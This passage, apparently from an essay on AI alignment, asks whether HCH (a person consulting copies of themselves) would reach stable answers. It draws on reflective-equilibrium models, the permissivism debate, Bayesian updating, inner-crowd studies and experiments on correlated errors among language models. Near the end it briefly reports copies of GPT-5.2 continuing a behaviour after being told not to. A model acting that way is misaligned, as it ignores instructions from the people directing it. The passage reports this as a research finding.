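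In 58% of the set-ups, more than one combination of commitments and theory achieved the highest possible score. In the original model, the number of these optima depended heavily on the weights. With the weight on account held at 0.1, the average number of optima rose from 2 to 27 as the weight on systematicity rose from 0.1 to 0.8 and the weight on faithfulness fell from 0.8 to 0.1. This complicates the finding that systematicity brings agents together. The increase probably happens because all theories with one principle get the same score for systematicity, however much they imply, so many different theories are nearly tied when little else counts.

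Freivogel and Cacean left out a faithfulness weight of zero because any single principle, combined with exactly the commitments it implies, would then be optimal. In the example with seven sentences, that would make fourteen optima, one for each sentence and one for each negation. Hugh and Harriet would have the same fourteen, since nothing would tie them to their starting commitments, but neither would have a reason to prefer one over another. The starting commitments that lead them to different answers therefore also keep each of them from ending almost anywhere.

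The variants changed the shape of the measures or how agents search. In one pair of variants, penalties grow in proportion to the number of mismatches instead of its square. The report's *Summary* describes a sharp boundary in these variants. If faithfulness has more weight than account, the best end points keep every starting commitment. If account has more weight, the theory always implies exactly the person's commitments at the end, however much faithfulness is lost. A small difference in weights across the boundary can therefore determine whether reflection can overturn a conviction.

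Beisbart and colleagues leave open where the weights should come from. They might belong to the method, vary with the topic, or be up to the person. If they are up to the person, Hugh and Harriet could start with identical judgments and still end at different points, because Harriet cares more about simplicity. Her weights would then be among her starting commitments.

How agents search also matters. In the original model, an agent compares every possible theory, and then every possible set of commitments. Real people usually change one thing at a time. When Freivogel and Cacean restricted agents to changing their view of one sentence at each step, only 33% of the end points were optimal, compared with 76% in the original model. At the others, no small change would help, but a larger one would.

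HCH could avoid this trap by examining every possible set of commitments. A reconstruction of one of Thomson's papers on the trolley problem uses 25 sentences, which allows about 850 billion sets. Although that is far too many for a person to examine and difficult for a computer, Hugh could give each set to a different copy of himself. The search would find every optimum, but it would not help him choose between two with the same score or make his optima the same as Harriet's.

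Freivogel and Cacean conclude that the results depend too much on the details of the set-up to support general claims about how well the variants perform. They also warn against extrapolating from nine sentences to realistic debates. So the percentages in these simulations don't estimate how often philosophers, or copies of Hugh, would agree. The simulations are more useful for identifying what makes agreement more or less likely, such as similar starting commitments and a preference for simple theories.

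### Several equilibria, or none

Critics of reflective equilibrium have long argued that one person may have several equilibria. David Copp objected that people can change their minds while the relevant facts stay the same, so the standard of justification changes too. D. W. Haslett argued that a person's judgments and principles may fit together in several ways, as Hugh's do when he starts with all five judgments. If so, it is unclear which combination he ought to believe, or which one HCH would report.

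T. M. Scanlon recommends tracing two equilibria back to the decision that separated them. He discusses equilibria reached by different people, but Hugh could do the same with two of his own. If he found that a loaded description had led him to give up his judgment about the dead friend on one run, he might discard that run. But he might also find both decisions reasonable, and Scanlon thinks two conflicting equilibria can then be equally justified. HCH could report both, or answer "undecided", which would describe Hugh's position accurately but give little help to someone who wants to know whether to keep a promise.

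A person might also have no equilibrium. Baumgaertner and Lassiter mention the permanent fence-sitter, who can always see something to be said for the other side. Beisbart and colleagues prove that this can't happen in their model, because the process always stops. An agent changes its commitments or theory only if the score goes up, so it can never return to a combination it has left. Since there are only finitely many combinations, it must eventually run out of improvements.

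The proof assumes that the list of sentences and the weights stay the same. But philosophers keep thinking of new cases, principles and distinctions, any of which can lower the score of a position that seemed finished. If Hugh's copies kept inventing new arguments, they could reach one equilibrium after another without ever reaching a last one. Changing weights could also prevent reflection from settling. Somebody who values simplicity after reading one argument and loyalty to their convictions after reading the next could keep returning to positions they had already abandoned.

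Christiano's proof that some J satisfies J = R[J] doesn't show that a person's reflection would ever settle, because it allows J to answer at random. Suppose Hugh always gives the opposite of J's answer to some yes-or-no question. If J returns yes with probability p, Hugh says yes with probability 1 − p. The two are equal only when p is ½, so the equation has a solution, but Hugh's "considered judgment" is a coin toss and he would never settle on an answer.

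Philosophers usually use "reflective equilibrium" for a state that the next good argument might disturb. People who write about AI alignment often use it for a final state, reached after the person has considered every argument. Hugh could be in equilibrium in the philosophers' sense many times without ever reaching a final state. Anyone who actually ran HCH would have to limit the size of the tree, and if Hugh's verdict about the dead friend kept changing as the tree grew, the answer would depend on the limit they chose.

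## Can two people rationally end at different answers while each has only one?

Suppose Hugh and Harriet both stop changing their minds but end at different answers. One of them may have reasoned badly, in which case more care would bring them together. Or perhaps neither has made a mistake, and they would still disagree after reasoning more carefully. Philosophers disagree about whether this second case is possible when two people have the same evidence.

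Those who think this is impossible accept uniqueness, the view that for any claim and any body of evidence, only one attitude to the claim is rational. An attitude can be belief, disbelief, suspended judgment or a precise degree of confidence. Their opponents accept permissivism, the view that the same evidence can sometimes rationally support more than one attitude. Permissivists still think that evidence can rule out some attitudes. Jackson (2019), in *A Defense of Intrapersonal Belief Permissivism*, accepts, for example, that the evidence most of us have requires us to believe that 1 + 1 = 2.

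The usual argument for permissivism starts from examples. Palaeontologists who have read the same papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems harsh to conclude that most of them are irrational. Defenders of uniqueness can reply that people rarely share all their evidence, since each has had different experiences. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, objects that if every experience were relevant evidence, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist has more evidence about dinosaurs than a philosopher who has shopped at more grocery stores in Ohio. The reply is stronger for ethics and religion, where personal experiences, such as a religious awakening, may well be relevant evidence.

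Schoenfield also doubts that rationality could be as fine-grained as uniqueness requires. Someone who keeps seeing black ravens will at some point have enough evidence to believe that all ravens are black. If only one response is ever rational, there must be an exact number of ravens, say 28, at which belief becomes rational. It is hard to see what would make 28 the right number, or how a rational person could recognize it.

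### One answer each

Permissivism could be true between people without being true within one person. Perhaps Hugh can rationally reach only one answer, and Harriet only a different one. Thomas Kelly argued in 2013 that Roger White's influential arguments for uniqueness leave this possibility open, because they show at most that no single person has two rational answers to choose from (as reported in Dogramaci and Horowitz 2016, *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*).

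Schoenfield explains how this is possible in terms of epistemic standards, which are among a person's starting commitments. A set of standards is a function from bodies of evidence to beliefs, which the person expects to lead to the truth. If more than one set of standards is rational, Anna may rationally believe a claim that Bob rationally rejects on the same evidence, because they weigh it differently. But each person's standards support only one of the two conclusions.

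Meacham (2013), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, divides uniqueness into two claims. Agent Uniqueness is the claim that each person has only one rational set of initial degrees of belief. Permission Parity is the claim that the same initial degrees of belief are rational for everyone. Someone who accepts the first and rejects the second thinks that each person has only one rational set, but that it differs from person to person.

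If the copies in HCH reason well, these positions lead to different predictions:

| Position | Prediction for HCH |
|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Base humans with the same evidence reach the same answer |
| Different people may differ, but each has one rational answer | Each base human's answer is stable, and it depends on who they are |
| One person may have several rational answers | Even one base human's answer may vary from run to run |

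The middle position fits the hypothesis that HCH's output depends on the person chosen, but observing that pattern wouldn't prove the position. If uniqueness is true and Harriet has an incurable blind spot, her answers may be stable and different from Hugh's but irrational. And even if Hugh could rationally reach either answer, his temperament may lead every copy of him to the same one.

### Could one person rationally go either way?

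You send a close friend an important message, and two days pass without a reply. They have been busy before, but they have also been liking posts online. In a draft book chapter, *The Case for Epistemic Options*, Jackson (2026) argues that you could rationally believe your friend is avoiding you, believe there is an innocent explanation, or suspend judgment. Most philosophers, including many permissivists, deny that one person can have such options. Jackson thinks they are common, because evidence often consists of different kinds of considerations that are hard to combine. A juror, for example, may have to weigh an eyewitness whose story has shifted against DNA evidence that has an innocent explanation. Jackson also thinks that when two explanations of the evidence are equally good, it is rational to believe either one.

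Jackson's 2019 paper uses a different case, from the philosopher Igor Douven. A juror concludes that Smith is guilty because his guilt best explains the evidence. Then, in a flash of insight, the juror sees that the evidence makes more sense if Smith's butler did it. Rationality doesn't require brilliance, so without that insight the juror could rationally have gone on believing Smith was guilty. This case matters less for HCH, since Hugh can ask any number of copies to look for explanations he has missed. Jackson sets aside fully idealized rationality and allows that uniqueness might be true of it.

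This reply works less well against the argument from mixed evidence. More copies could produce a longer list of considerations on each side, but Hugh would still have to weigh them against each other. If his standards determine exactly how to weigh them, he has one answer. Schoenfield's definition guarantees this, because a function gives only one output for each input. But a real person's standards may not be so complete. People who changed sides on a trolley problem within a week, without learning anything relevant, may have had no settled way of weighing one death against five.

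*In Defense of Intrapersonal Permissivism* goes further, arguing that there is little difference between the two kinds of permissivism and that cases of one can be turned into cases of the other. One of its arguments adapts a test from the theory of rational choice. Suppose Hugh finds one theory simpler and its rival better at explaining his intuitions, and he can't say that either is better overall. If they were equal, making the first theory slightly simpler would make it better overall. If he still can't choose after that change, the theories were never equal, and he has no common scale for simplicity and explanatory power. Philosophers often use this lack of a common scale to explain why two people may rationally prefer different theories, but it would also allow Hugh to rationally prefer one theory on Monday and the other on Tuesday.

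### The same argument, two starting points

Bayesians, who represent beliefs as probabilities, can explain precisely how someone could have only one rational answer. A person starts with prior probabilities and updates them by conditionalization, which means that after learning E, their new probability for a claim is their old probability for it given E. As Meacham points out, the priors and the evidence together determine everything the person should believe afterwards. So even if Hugh could rationally have started life with different priors, he has only one rational response to new evidence given the priors he has. If two of his runs start with the same priors and evidence but end with different probabilities, at least one run has failed to conditionalize correctly.

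Take the claim that deception can harm someone who never discovers it. Hugh's prior odds on the claim are 9:1, a probability of 90%. Harriet's are 1:9, or 10%. Both then meet an argument in favour of it, and they agree that so good an argument would be ten times as likely to exist if the claim were true as if it were false. This is the argument's likelihood ratio, and the rule for updating is:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

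Hugh's odds rise to 90:1, or about 99%, and Harriet's rise to 10:9, or about 53%. They have read the same argument, agreed about its strength and updated correctly, yet Hugh is nearly certain and Harriet is almost undecided. To become as confident as Hugh is now, she would have needed an argument with a likelihood ratio of 810, since 810 × 1/9 = 90.

More arguments of the same strength would bring them together, provided that the arguments are independent:

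| Arguments with a likelihood ratio of 10 | Hugh | Harriet | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| One | 98.9% | 52.6% | 46 |
| Two | 99.9% | 91.7% | 8 |
| Three | 99.99% | 99.1% | 0.9 |

Hugh's odds are still 81 times Harriet's in every row. The difference between their probabilities shrinks only because the arguments all support the same side. In philosophy, there are usually good arguments on both sides. If every argument for the claim came with an equally strong one against it, Hugh would end at 90% and Harriet at 10%, however many they read.

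This example also assumes that Hugh and Harriet agree about likelihoods. *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* (Tokhadze 2022) discusses a form of objectivity that concerns only likelihoods and puts no substantive constraint on priors or final probabilities. But people may disagree about likelihoods too. Suppose Hugh and Harriet instead start at even odds and consider three cases of hidden deception. Hugh treats his intuition about each case as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. Harriet has the same intuitions but thinks she would have them whether or not the claim were true, so her ratio is 1. Hugh ends at 99.9% and Harriet stays at 50%.

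Real people can move even further apart. Kelly, in *Online Papers*, describes a finding from psychology that when two people disagree about something, such as whether capital punishment deters crime, and then see the same mixed evidence, they tend to become more confident of their original views.

### When opinions merge

A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 seems to offer more hope. Suppose that two people with probabilities P and Q see the same endless sequence of observations, x₁, x₂ and so on, and that both update by conditionalization. Suppose also that they agree about which events have probability zero. Then each of them should be certain that their opinions will merge:

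the largest value of |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)| tends to 0 as n grows

A can be any event that the whole sequence would settle. The two people will eventually give almost the same probability to every such event, even if their initial probabilities were very different.

For example, Hugh and Harriet might know that a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Hugh's odds on two-thirds are 9:1 and Harriet's are 1:9. After 30 tosses with 20 heads, the likelihood ratio is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in favour of two-thirds, so Hugh is 99.99% confident that the coin favours heads and Harriet is 99.1% confident. But if Harriet had started by giving two-thirds a probability of zero, no number of tosses would have moved her.

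Meacham warns that some convergence theorems apply only in the long run, and that some show only that people will expect to get closer to the truth. All of them make assumptions about the evidence, such as that it is accurate and can distinguish between the hypotheses.

Reflection in HCH doesn't meet the conditions for merging. The copies make no new observations, so nothing corresponds to the tosses of the coin. They find new arguments, but an ideal Bayesian would have nothing to learn from these. De Canson's *Beliefs about unobserved* describes one version of the Bayesian view as requiring people to be logically omniscient, meaning that they already know what follows logically from what. Ideal versions of Hugh and Harriet would have seen every implication of their beliefs at the outset, and any remaining disagreement would last.

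Since real people aren't logically omniscient, we might count the discovery of an argument as evidence, as the example with the likelihood ratio of 10 did. Hugh and Harriet still wouldn't share an endless supply of evidence, because each would see only the arguments that their own copies thought of, and the good ones might run out. Asking a thousand copies whether an argument is convincing would give Hugh little more evidence than asking a few, because the copies share his blind spots.

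Even new observations might not resolve the disagreement. Compatibilists and their opponents can agree about every fact of neuroscience and still disagree about whether free will is compatible with determinism. If both views predict the same observations, the likelihood ratio is always 1, and the theorem doesn't apply to the disagreement.

Hugh and Harriet could still come to agree, because an argument can be decisive without new observations. For example, a proof that White can force a win at chess would convince anyone who could follow it. But the theorem gives no reason to expect arguments this decisive about harm or free will.

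### Oxford, Harvard and the belief pills

Suppose Hugh's answer is stable, but he learns that he holds it because of his temperament or upbringing, and that he would have been equally sure of the opposite if those had been different. Should he still trust his answer?

The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised this worry about himself in 2000. As a student at Oxford, he came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from statements whose truth depends on how the world is. He later realized that he would have rejected the distinction if he had studied at Harvard. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, notes that people often dismiss one another's views by saying, for instance, that someone holds a belief only because they are a Christian or an American. Such influences are so common that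 some philosophers worry that many of our beliefs are unjustified.

White uses a similar thought against permissivism. White imagines two pills, one that makes you believe a defendant is guilty and one that makes you believe the defendant is innocent. Examining the evidence seems a better way to find the truth than taking one of the pills at random, but White asks why it would be better if the evidence makes either belief rational.

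Schoenfield replies that Hugh expects his own standards to lead to the truth. A random pill might give him a belief that conflicts with those standards, or replace them with standards he trusts less. He can't justify his standards without relying on them, but neither can someone who accepts uniqueness. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that this appeal to standards doesn't solve the problem. Schoenfield acknowledges the awkward consequence that, if several sets of standards are rational and only some lead to the truth, a person with the right ones is simply lucky. To keep his belief, Hugh has to think he is one of the lucky ones.

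Cohen's worry requires a further reply, because it concerns an influence that has already had its effect. Schoenfield distinguishes two things that Hugh might learn about his belief:

- It may be irrational. Suppose you solve a logic problem and then discover that your teacher tossed a coin to decide whether to put a reason-distorting drug in your coffee. You should become less confident of your answer.
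- It may be false, though it would have been rational either way. Suppose you believe in God because you grew up in a religious community, and elsewhere you would have become an atheist on the same evidence. If both views are rational, your upbringing ensured that you would have a rational belief.

Schoenfield argues that only the first discovery should reduce your confidence. Her example is a perfectly rational man who sits in a cave, free from outside influence, and concludes that God exists. He knows that atheism would have been equally rational. If he sets aside all his reasoning, he has no grounds for thinking he chose correctly. A principle that required him to give up his belief for this reason would rule out every permissive case, with or without irrelevant influences. According to Schoenfield, Vavova held in an unpublished manuscript that people should lower their confidence even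 in permissive cases.

This distinction helps show which influences on HCH should worry Hugh. If his judgment about a murderer depends on which case a copy happened to read first, that influence is more like the drug, because the order of the cases has no bearing on what the murderer deserves. Temperament is harder to classify. If extraversion makes Hugh overlook a valid excuse, it has distorted his reasoning. If it makes him care more about social harmony, it may have given him a different but equally rational way of weighing excuses.

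Schoenfield is less confident that Cohen could keep his belief than that the religious believer could. Cohen acquired his view as an adult, so it may conflict with standards he already had, whereas beliefs from childhood usually shape the rest of a person's outlook. Hugh could ask his copies to look for such conflicts. But this test favours his oldest biases, because they have had the most time to shape his other views.

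### Trusting someone else's HCH

Even if Hugh can reasonably trust his own conclusion, it doesn't follow that anybody else should. White imagines a student who has no view about the analytic/synthetic distinction. She knows that she will rationally accept it if she goes to one university and rationally reject it if she goes to the other. When the letter of admission arrives, she learns what she will come to believe, but it would be absurd for her to start believing it that day.

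The designer of an AI system could be in the same position. Suppose she has no view about secret promises and knows that Hugh's HCH would condemn breaking them while Harriet's would not. If she thinks both answers are rational, drawing Hugh's name from a hat shouldn't persuade her that he is right. Schoenfield accepts this consequence. On her view, you should defer to a better-informed person, or to your own future self, only if they weigh evidence as you do. An atheist who thinks theism is equally rational needn't defer to a priest about miracles, even if the priest knows far more about the Bible.

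Dogramaci and Horowitz give a reason to prefer uniqueness. We encourage one another to be rational, and they think the best explanation of why this is worthwhile is that it lets us rely on what others tell us. If all rational people use the same reliable rules, a rational colleague can act as your surrogate, reaching the conclusion you would have reached from the same evidence. Otherwise, you have to investigate each person's rules before believing them. Hugh's copies can be one another's surrogates even if uniqueness is false, since they share his standards. But the designer can treat Hugh as her surrogate only if uniqueness is true and he is rational, or if she happens to share his standards.

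### A verdict or a probability?

A base human who knows all this might decide to report uncertainty instead of a verdict. Walker (2022) gives an argument for doing so in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*. In the example, four political philosophers, including John Rawls, must each bet two billion lives for or against their own theory. A cruel god tells them that uniqueness holds and that exactly one of them has reasoned correctly. Two billion people survive if all four bet on their own theories, and six billion survive if all four bet against them.

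If the four are equally good reasoners, each should think there is only a one-in-four chance that they are the one who reasoned correctly. Hugh would be in a similar position if he accepted uniqueness and regarded the defenders of three rival theories as his equals. HCH should then report that Hugh's theory is probably false, even if it is at least as likely as any of the others.

Permissivism allows Hugh to say that his rivals have reasoned perfectly well too, but Walker doubts that this is enough to justify a verdict. If Hugh is 51% confident of his theory and divides the rest equally among the other three, he must be about 84% confident that each rival has reached a false conclusion without making a mistake. Each rival can say the same about him. Hugh could also give Schoenfield's reply here, but the more rivals he has, the luckier he must think he is.

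On the other hand, people who suspend judgment whenever their equals disagree with them would have few convictions left about morality, politics or religion. Yarandi (2023) argues that learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief can give someone a reason to address the worry it raises without giving them enough reason to abandon the belief. Hugh could take a similar middle course by keeping his view for now and asking some copies to make the best case for Harriet's.

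If Hugh does hedge, he needs a way to choose a number. He might average his final probability with Harriet's, which gives about 76%, or average their priors to get 50% and then update on the argument's likelihood ratio of 10, which gives about 91%. Neither method is obviously right, and his choice will reflect his standards.

Even the decision to hedge may depend on temperament. Jackson's 2026 chapter discusses a proposal by Richard Pettigrew, who follows William James in treating belief as taking a risk. Someone who believes a claim may be right or badly wrong, and can avoid error by suspending judgment, but only by missing the truth as well. If different attitudes to this risk are rational, a bold Hugh could answer "yes" and a cautious Hugh "undecided" on the same evidence. So HCH's output could depend on the person even if every base human tried to be modest.

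Hugh could avoid some of these problems by explaining how he reached his answer. Instead of "99%", he could report that he started at odds of 9:1 and found an argument with a likelihood ratio of 10. Harriet could then replace his prior odds with her own and arrive at 53%. This would work only if they agreed on the argument's strength and Hugh could tell which of his convictions came from arguments and which he had held from the start.

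## What does consulting copies of oneself add, and can other people's views be brought in?

Hugh's copies share his blind spots, so their opinions should be worth less to him than other people's. How much less depends on how strongly the copies' errors correlate. Suppose Hugh puts one question to n copies and averages their answers. If each answer has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two copies correlate at r, the variance of the average is:

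s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The part of the variance that depends on n shrinks as Hugh adds copies, because slips that affect only some of them cancel out. The rest, s²r, stays the same however many copies he consults. Averaging k people with independent errors would reduce the variance to s²/k, so averaging unlimited copies reduces it as much as averaging 1/r independent people. With a correlation of 0.6, that is about 1.7 people.

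| Copies consulted | Worth in independent people if r = 0.6 | Worth in independent people if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 1.66 | 1.11 |
| Unlimited | 1.67 | 1.11 |

In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's week-long study of sacrificial dilemmas, a person's two ratings of the same dilemma correlated at 0.66. If such dilemmas have right answers, asking one person about them endlessly would be about as informative as asking one and a half people once each.

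### Guessing the same number twice

Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked the same questions again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. But an immediate second guess helped only about a tenth as much as someone else's guess, and a second guess three weeks later helped about a third as much.

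A much larger data set comes from a Dutch casino chain, which offered €100,000 to the visitor who came closest to guessing how many small objects were in a container shaped like a champagne glass. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analyses 1.2 million guesses from three years of this competition. Many visitors guessed repeatedly, and their guesses improved with practice. After removing the effect of practice, the paper estimates that averaging unlimited guesses from one person would be as accurate as averaging single guesses from between 1.46 and 1.57 people.

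They explain this by dividing each person's error into a lasting personal bias, with variance τ² across people, and random noise, with variance σ². Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise, so the average of unlimited guesses from one person is as accurate as the average of single guesses from 1 + σ²/τ² people. This number equals 1/r, since r = τ²/(τ² + σ²). In the casino data, τ² was about twice σ².

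Waiting between guesses made them more useful. The correlation between a visitor's first two guesses fell from over 0.8 when they entered both at once to about 0.5 when several weeks had passed. Even with unlimited time between guesses, one person's guesses would have been worth slightly less than those of two people. HCH gets no benefit from waiting, because every copy comes from the same moment in Hugh's life, so guesses entered at the same time are the closer comparison. At a correlation of 0.8, unlimited copies are worth only 1.25 people. Fresh copies of Hugh might agree even more closely, since a visitor who enters several guesses at once to win a prize has a reason to spread them out.

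Consulting other people doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. In 2015 the geometric mean of all the guesses was 86% too high, and more guessers would only have estimated that wrong number more precisely.

All these experiments concern factual estimates with known answers. A theory of harm can't be checked against a known answer, and averages are of little use for questions like whether to accept a principle. The casino experiment probably also makes repeated guessing look more useful than it would be in philosophy. Because all the visitors saw the same container, their personal biases came mainly from differences in eyesight, geometry and understanding of the task. Van Dolder and van den Assem expect other subjects to add further sources of personal bias. Hugh and Harriet's different convictions about harm would be one such source.

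HCH can also divide a question among copies, as well as average their answers. To estimate the number of pearls in a container, Hugh could ask one copy for the container's volume, another for the size of a pearl and a third for how tightly spheres pack. The formula doesn't limit how much dividing the work could help. In the chess example, it doesn't matter that the copies think alike, because each only has to report correctly on one position.

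But dividing a question among copies can also make a shared bias worse. If Hugh overestimates lengths by 10% and multiplies his copies' estimates of a box's height, width and depth, his figure for the volume will be 33% too high. When the question is about the dead friend, the replies at the bottom of the tree are Hugh's own judgments about imagined cases, and the copies above them build on those judgments, including any bias in them.

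### When does a copy's agreement count as evidence?

A student cheats in a logic exam by looking at three friends' answers. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad both have another. But the student remembers seeing Chad copy from Beth, so their agreement doesn't seem a good reason to side with them.

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett uses this case to examine a challenge from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Many philosophers hold that an opinion that depends completely on another adds no support to it. Lackey argued in 2013 that it can add support if the dependence is autonomous, which requires Chad to critically assess Beth's reliability and whether her answer fits his other beliefs. If he merely parrots her, his opinion adds nothing, but Lackey thinks his irrationality is enough to explain why.

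Barnett agrees that Chad's opinion can count if Chad thinks for himself, but says this is because an observer could not have predicted that he would agree with Beth. If Chad double-checks Beth's answers but never changes them, his agreement is no evidence that she is right. If he has a 50% chance of catching any mistake, it is some evidence. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six, and Chad never rejects a correct answer. Before Chad checks her answer, the odds that she is right are 5:1. If he agrees, they rise to 10:1, because he would have rejected half of her wrong answers.

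A copy of Hugh who checks another copy's argument is autonomous in Lackey's sense, so one check may well be useful, but further checks by copies may add less. Three people who each had an independent 50% chance of catching a mistake would raise the odds to 40:1. If half of Hugh's mistakes are slips that any copy would notice and the other half come from shared blind spots, the odds would stay at 10:1 however many copies checked the argument.

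In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright distinguishes deciding for oneself from having a different perspective, and argues that both kinds of independence make a mistaken consensus less likely because they allow more varied criticism. Hugh can have his copies decide for themselves by not showing them one another's answers, but he can't give them different perspectives.

Barnett's test also depends on what the observer already knows. Hugh may not know how stable his judgment is, so he can learn something from the first few replies, even if later ones add almost nothing.

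### Do like-minded people harden one another's views?

Real people may not discount agreement so carefully. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) asked 63 people in Colorado to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. If HCH had the same effect, Hugh and Harriet's final answers would be further apart than their first reactions.

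Psychologists have proposed several explanations for this kind of result, and they don't all apply to copies:

- People in a like-minded group hear new arguments, mostly for the side they already favour. Hugh's copies all know the same arguments, but each may think of different ones, and a combined list would probably favour his side.
- People want the rest of the group to think well of them. This matters less in HCH, where a copy may not even know which answer the copy above it prefers, unless the wording gives this away.
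- People become more confident when others agree with them. Hugh could resist this by remembering that the others are copies of him.

Discussion doesn't always have this effect. *Deliberative Distortions?* examines 21 Deliberative Polls, events at which a sample of citizens discusses policy in small groups with moderators and balanced briefing papers. Across 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue, there was no strong or regular tendency towards more extreme views. These groups were mixed, so members heard objections from people who actually believed them. Hugh could give his copies balanced briefing papers, but none of them would start out disagreeing with him.

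### Copies of an AI model

Researchers can't copy Hugh, but they can easily run an AI model many times. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) does this with questions that require a rough estimate of a quantity, much like the casino's. In three of its four data sets, errors correlated at about 0.9 between two answers from the same model and about 0.6 between answers from two different models. In the fourth, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.37.

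These figures show that errors can correlate between individuals as well as within them. If the errors of one person's copies correlate at r and those of different people at q, the average of unlimited copies is as accurate as the average of (1 − q)/(r − q) people. By this measure, unlimited answers from one model were equivalent to single answers from about 1.3 models in three of the data sets and 1.7 in the other. But adding other models didn't help much either. In one data set, averaging across 15 models did not reduce their typical bias, whereas it would have reduced independent biases by a factor of almost four.

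Philosophers also share teachers and read the same books, so a majority of them is weaker evidence than an equally large majority of independent thinkers would be. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* uses jury theorems, which give the probability that a majority is right, to estimate how much this dependence matters.

Research on AI models that grade other models' answers has found similar limits. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average error correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, though independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. The errors of two judges that differed only in the random seed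 used in training correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Such a pair is more like identical twins than two copies of Hugh, because each was trained separately.

Choosing highly competent judges may not make their errors more independent. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors correlate more strongly among accurate models and among models from the same developer. If this is also true of people, a designer who picks the most capable philosophers as base humans may get people who make the same mistakes.

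Hugh could look for shared mistakes by checking whether his copies' answers contradict each other. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a shared error leaves no contradiction if it is internally consistent. Harriet's conviction that only experiences can harm anyone would pass such a check whether or not it is true. Researchers can sometimes detect a model's shared errors from its internal activity, but Hugh and Harriet can't.

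#### Discussion or a simple vote

Copies of a model can also discuss a question before giving a final answer. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested this with 23 fairly small models. Three copies of a model answered a question separately, then read one another's reasoning and could revise their answers in two further rounds before voting. For comparison, nine copies of the same model each answered once and voted without discussion, so both methods used nine answers.

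| Average percentage correct | One copy | Three copies discuss, then vote | Nine copies vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic multiple-choice questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Discussion beat a single copy by between 3 and 7 points, but it did no better than the vote, and on common-sense questions it did worse. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, also found that voting explains most of the gains researchers had credited to discussion. They proved that in their mathematical model of debate, a round of discussion does not, on average, change an agent's confidence in the right answer. Some agents come to see their mistakes, but others lose confidence in correct answers. When Choi and colleagues changed the process to favour corrections, discussion became more useful.

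This is weak evidence about HCH, whose promise rests mainly on dividing questions up. In these experiments every copy worked on the whole question, whether the copies discussed it or voted on it. The questions were also short and had known answers. A philosophical argument may have many steps, and copies who only voted on its conclusion would have no chance to find a faulty step.

#### Where long conversations end

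In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of AI models discuss 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. They used a program to map each message to a point in space, with similar messages close together. Conversations between copies of the same model started in a similar place across models but ended in a different region for each model. For every model, the nearest other model's end points were further away than the typical spread of its own. Ko and Geiping also repeated some conversations with different random seeds, and these conversations ended in similar regions.

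This pattern looks like convergence within each person but not between people, although the regions largely reflect style. Claude Haiku, for instance, tended to end up commenting on the conversation itself. Ko and Geiping therefore also asked the models how far they agreed with the statement under discussion. When neither copy had a side to defend, each model settled at its own level of support. Grok 4.1 remained fairly supportive, while Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint. Unlike the groups in Colorado, the copies didn't grow steadily more extreme.

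In the experiments described in *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two copies of a model talked about anything they liked for 30 turns. Copies of GPT-5.2 kept designing procedures and frameworks, even after being told not to. Other models have no characteristic end point. Copies of OLMo, for example, ended up discussing physics in one run and exchanging breathing exercises in another, like a person whose reflection depends on the path it takes. Many of these conversations ended with the copies repeating the same sentence to each other. Hugh would probably notice if he were repeating himself, so such end points are a poor guide to where human reflection would lead.

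### Reading and imitating opponents

If copies of Hugh lack a different perspective, he could try to get one from Harriet's writings by attaching a chapter of hers to a question. A copy who reads it may find an argument that none of them would have thought of.

He could also argue against himself. The psychologists Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a second estimate based on those reasons. Van Dolder and van den Assem cite their work as evidence that averaging one's own guesses helps more when the second guess rests on different knowledge or assumptions, which lowers r in the formula. Hugh could attach the same instruction to half of his questions, but his copies would still find only reasons he is capable of thinking of.

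A more ambitious plan is for some copies to answer as Harriet would. Experiments with AI models suggest that this may add less variety than it seems to. When Ferreira and colleagues told copies of a model to adopt different personalities, accuracy fell. Choosing personalities that differed more from one another recovered some of the loss but did not make the copies' first answers disagree more often. Ko and Geiping found that GPT models told to oppose a statement sometimes drifted towards supporting it. Hugh might similarly begin by defending Harriet's view of harm and gradually make concessions that she never would.

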